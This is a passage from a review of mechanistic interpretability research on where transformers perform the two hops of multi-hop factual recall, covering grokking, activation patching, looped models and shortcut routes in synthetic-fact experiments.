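| Subject and bridge entity | 15.8% | 15.6% | 2.3% |
| Subject and answer | 15.9% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Bridge entity and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% |

Replacing only the bridge entity redirected almost a quarter of the capital questions and most of the author questions. Replacing random sets of features, matched in number and layer to the full three-part swaps, almost never redirected either kind of question. This is good evidence that the model can use the composed route on many prompts.

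Birardi and Paulo did not hold the bridge entity fixed when they replaced the city, so the change could act through either route. The 8.3% in the subject row therefore doesn't measure the direct route's share for capitals. It doesn't measure the total effect either, because typing a different city into the prompt would change the answer far more often if the model knew the capitals.

The bottom row suggests that the rates partly measure how well the interventions work. Replacing all three entities is the most complete change, so it should work best. For authors, it succeeded only 5.6% of the time, compared with 63.3% for replacing the book alone. Trying every combination and adjusting the strength for each pair raised the success rate for capitals to 72.8%.

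Replacing the answer as well as the bridge entity raised the rate for capitals from 24.1% to 43.6%, but this gain is harder to interpret. It could come from a direct route from the city to its original capital, which replacing only the state would leave in place. It could also arise because the state was incompletely replaced, or because amplifying features for the new capital promotes that capital whatever the model does with the state.

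The importance scores in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* can't separate the two routes either, because they come from changing the subject entity, which changes both the bridge entity and the answer.

A researcher could run the paired swaps at successive layers, inserting California into the Dallas prompt and recording the mediated effect each time. The swap should move the answer towards Sacramento until the model has used Texas to retrieve Austin, and should have little effect after that. The layer where the effect fades would indicate the depth of the second hop, even if a direct route had already made Austin readable. The researcher would need to replace the bridge entity at every position that carries it, because a copy of Texas left at another token could make the effect fade too early.

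## Where do the hops fall in models trained on data without shortcuts?

Researchers who study an ordinary language model have to guess which subjects its training text linked directly to their answers. Training a model on invented facts removes most of this guesswork, because nobody else has written about the entities and the researchers decide whether a subject ever appears with its answer. They can also give every entity a similar number of facts, so that none appears much more often than the others.

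The main layer studies of this kind share a design. Entities and relations are made-up tokens, and a two-hop prompt is a subject followed by two relations. Researchers train the model on single facts and a sample of two-hop questions with their answers, then test it on two-hop questions they held back. Only the held-back questions are free of subject-answer co-occurrence, since each training question shows its subject and answer together.

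### A circuit in eight layers

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They built two-hop questions from 95% of these 40,000 facts and showed the model the other 5% only as single facts. In one run, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop questions for every fact in the 95%, or 273,600 in total.

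The model learned its training data in about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-back questions never exceeded 9.2% during that time, and approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. This delay between fitting the training data and handling new cases is called grokking.

Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens and activation patching to map the computation on 300 training questions. After grokking, the first five layers retrieved the bridge entity and held it at the first relation's position, while carrying the second relation forward. The top three layers combined the bridge entity with the second relation to retrieve the answer, which clearly matches the sequential account.

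Before grokking, the same model already answered the training questions correctly, and the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5. But changing the hidden state there had little effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly memorising, going directly from the three input tokens to the answer. A researcher who only read the hidden states at that stage could have reported a first hop at layer 5 that the model barely used.

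They explain the later switch by how much each method has to store. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, a total of 313,600 items. Composing means storing at most 80,000, with one copy of the facts in the lower layers and another in the upper layers for the second hop. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, the model learned to compose sooner when training included more two-hop questions per fact.

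The explanation also implies that the upper layers will store a fact only if training uses it as a second hop. When a question combined two facts that the model had seen only as single facts, accuracy stayed at zero through two million steps.

### More evidence for layer 5

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the bridge entity more strictly in a similar eight-layer model. They took the hidden state at the first relation of one question and inserted it into another question with a different subject and different relations. The patch counted as a success only if the model applied the new question's second relation to the old question's bridge entity. In real-world terms, a state representing John Lennon, taken from a question about Yoko Ono's spouse, should produce "Liverpool" in a question about a birthplace. The state comes from before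 the original question's second relation, so it can't already contain that question's answer.

These patches worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and Ye and colleagues chose layer 5 as their reference point. The patches almost never worked during the memorisation stage. Yet at that stage, before the model could use the bridge entity, the logit lens could already read it at layer 5 in 92.1% of cases for facts used in the training questions. That figure rose only to 98.8% once the model had begun to compose.

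Zhang and colleagues, who ran the patching test on invented facts described earlier, also place the transition at layer 5. At the second relation, the logit lens mostly shows the relation itself through layer 5. From layer 6, the relation fades and the answer becomes more probable. During memorisation, however, the answer became readable before the model had clearly formed the bridge entity.

They also blocked attention from the second relation to the first, three layers at a time. Blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 cut accuracy nearly to zero. A direct lookup could have picked up the first relation in the lower layers, so this timing suggests the upper layers need the result of the first hop. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to its subject did the most damage in the lower layers.

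That contrast may explain why some second hops fail. When the model trains on a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the facts that had appeared only singly and trained layers 6 to 8 to look them up from layer-5 hidden states instead of from tokens. Accuracy on two-hop questions using those facts rose substantially, even though no such questions were added to the training data. This is good evidence that the second hops had failed because the upper layers hadn't learned to look up those facts.

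Their other remedy was a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice so that facts learned for the first hop are also available for the second. The table compares it with the ordinary model on held-out questions.

| How training used the first-hop fact | How training used the second-hop fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In two-hop questions | In two-hop questions | About 100% | 100% |
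| Only singly | In two-hop questions | Over 80% | 97% |
| In two-hop questions | Only singly | Near 0% | 97% |
| Only singly | Only singly | Near 0% | 84% |

The studies report different results for the first hop in the bottom row. Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity at layer 5 even on these questions. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) could read it in an ordinary eight-layer model only from layer 7 onward, which would leave too few layers for a second hop.

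The amount of training might explain the difference. When a bridge entity came from a fact that had appeared only on its own in training, Ye and colleagues could read the entity at layer 5 in 67.7% of cases during memorisation and in 99.8% by the final stage. If so, the layer of the first hop depends on when in training researchers measure it and on how training used the fact, even in a fully controlled model.

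### The right order without composition

Composition may require first-hop facts to be in lower layers and second-hop facts in higher ones. Balesni and colleagues tried to put them there in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, using their invented people, spouses and birth cities. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on who was married to whom, then only layers 12 to 24 on where the spouses were born, and finally all the layers on two-hop questions about some of the people. They went through these stages twice.

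On two-hop questions about the remaining people, the model still did no better than chance. Its loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the right answers, fell slightly but stayed close to the chance level.

Balesni and colleagues had another reason to doubt that order was the only obstacle. If training scattered facts at random across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order. Two-hop accuracy should then have been around 50% without any intervention, but it was at chance.

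The experiment doesn't establish exactly where the facts ended up, because the final stage could have changed any layer. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts. Still, the result shows that teaching the two kinds of fact to the appropriate layers does not guarantee composition.

The retraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that composition depends on how the bridge entity is presented during training. In both studies, the researchers trained later layers on second-hop facts. Balesni and colleagues presented the bridge entity as a name in the prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues presented it as the kind of hidden state that the first hop produces. Only the hidden-state version led to composition. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but Balesni and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their result. A model learns to produce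 "John Lennon" as the answer to one fact and to receive "John Lennon" as the input to another, and the two representations may not match.

They also tried to encourage the first hop directly by adding a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve.

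### Shortcuts in invented data

Invented facts rule out links learned from ordinary text, but how researchers generate the data can introduce new shortcuts. Kohli and colleagues found one while training looped models on chains of up to 40 hops. Some of these models also did well on chains of 80 hops, which would have required them to resolve several hops in a single layer.

Kohli and colleagues ran a model on a 60-hop question and replaced its hidden states one at a time with states from another 60-hop question. Replacing the states at the last few relations affected the answer most. The model was inferring the answer from the end of the question, without following the chain of relations from the subject.

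A graph like the one in the two-hop studies shows how this can happen. Each entity there has only 20 of the 200 relations, so any given relation applies to about a tenth of the 2,000 entities. The number of chains that follow a particular sequence of k relations is about

2,000 × 0.1ᵏ.

That gives 20 chains for two relations, 2 for three and 0.2 for four. If a question ends with a particular sequence of four relations, that sequence usually fits in only one place in the graph, so it nearly determines the answer.

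In such a graph, the two relations in a two-hop question also narrow the answer to about 20 candidates, even without the subject, so a guess among them would be right about 5% of the time. This could account for some of the 9.2% accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw before grokking, but not the near-perfect accuracy afterwards.

Kohli and colleagues fixed the problem by giving every entity every relation and ensuring that no two entities shared the same target for any relation. Each possible subject then leads to a different answer, so a model can't infer anything about the answer from the relations alone. A model trained on this data, running its four layers eight times, learned chains of up to 16 hops. With more passes at test time, it could handle 24 hops, which is still far short of 80.

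Lin and colleagues found a direct route in a one-layer model trained to copy the names of bridge entities. This route is harder to prevent, because it forms even when subject and answer never appear together. In the easiest version of the task, each subject has only one possible answer, so a link from subject to answer is enough. With more first-hop relations, a subject has several possible answers. Adding up a separate score for each token then works less well, because the subject's score is high for all of those answers, whatever the relation.

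GPT-2 and 12-layer models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma also became less accurate as the number of relations grew. Lin and colleagues infer that standard transformers tend to use the same shortcut. Similar accuracy curves are fairly weak evidence for that, but the researchers also compared hidden states. In standard GPT-2, the state produced by a subject and first relation did not come to resemble the state for the bridge entity. With stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights, the two states did become similar, and accuracy on the harder tasks largely recovered. Training settings may affect which route a model learns, even when the facts and architecture stay the same.

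Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) provide some theoretical support for this kind of shortcut in *Feature Resemblance*. They proved that training a simplified one-block transformer can give entities with a shared property similar representations, so that a fact learned about one carries over to the other. They treat two-hop reasoning with copied bridge entities as a case of this. The representation of a subject linked to a bridge entity becomes similar to the bridge entity's, so facts about the bridge entity carry over to the subject without a second lookup in a later layer.

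### From small models to pretrained ones

The layer-5 models were trained on about seven two-hop questions for every usable fact, and Balesni and colleagues say it isn't clear whether ordinary pretraining text provides a similar ratio. With fewer two-hop questions, training may do little to make a model store a second copy of each fact in its upper layers. Wang and colleagues suggest this could explain why Yang and colleagues found better evidence for the first hop than for the second in pretrained models.

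The earlier result from Karmim and colleagues supports this concern in a setting closer to natural language. Two-hop accuracy never rose above 2% for invented people who appeared only in ordinary biographies, whatever text the researchers added about the other people. Each fact needed to answer a question about the biography-only people had appeared only on its own, as in the bottom row of the table above. Accuracy was no better in models with up to 774 million parameters tested without the added text, or in a Llama-style model tested with it.

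Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2%, even for the people whose facts the added text had connected. Karmim and colleagues did not examine layers.

Pretrained models can do better than this when only one of the facts is new. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented first-hop facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. The second-hop facts, such as who created that language, had to come from pretraining. Across 63 types of question, the model could recall the second fact about 65% of the time and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. If all its correct answers came from questions where it could recall the second fact, it combined the two facts on roughly 31% of those questions (0.20/0.65).

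No pretraining document could have linked the fictional person to the language's creator, and Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts cannot explain the result. That seems too strong, because the direct route that Lin and colleagues found also needs no text that mentions both the subject and the answer. Learning that someone likes Scala might make that person's representation more like Scala's, which would directly raise the score of Scala's creator. Still, half-invented questions would be a good basis for a layer study. They exclude ordinary subject–answer shortcuts but leave the second fact where pretraining stored it, and researchers could generate many more of them than the 13 correct answers available from OLMo.

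The layer numbers are unlikely to transfer. Layer 5 of 8 is 63% of the way up the small models, whereas Biran and colleagues could first read the bridge entity, on average, between 14% and 34% of the way up theirs. The two figures come from different methods and prompts. In the Imagine prompt, both relations come before the subject. In the small models' prompts, the second relation comes after the position where the models find the bridge entity, and this order may make the two hops easier to separate than in ordinary English.
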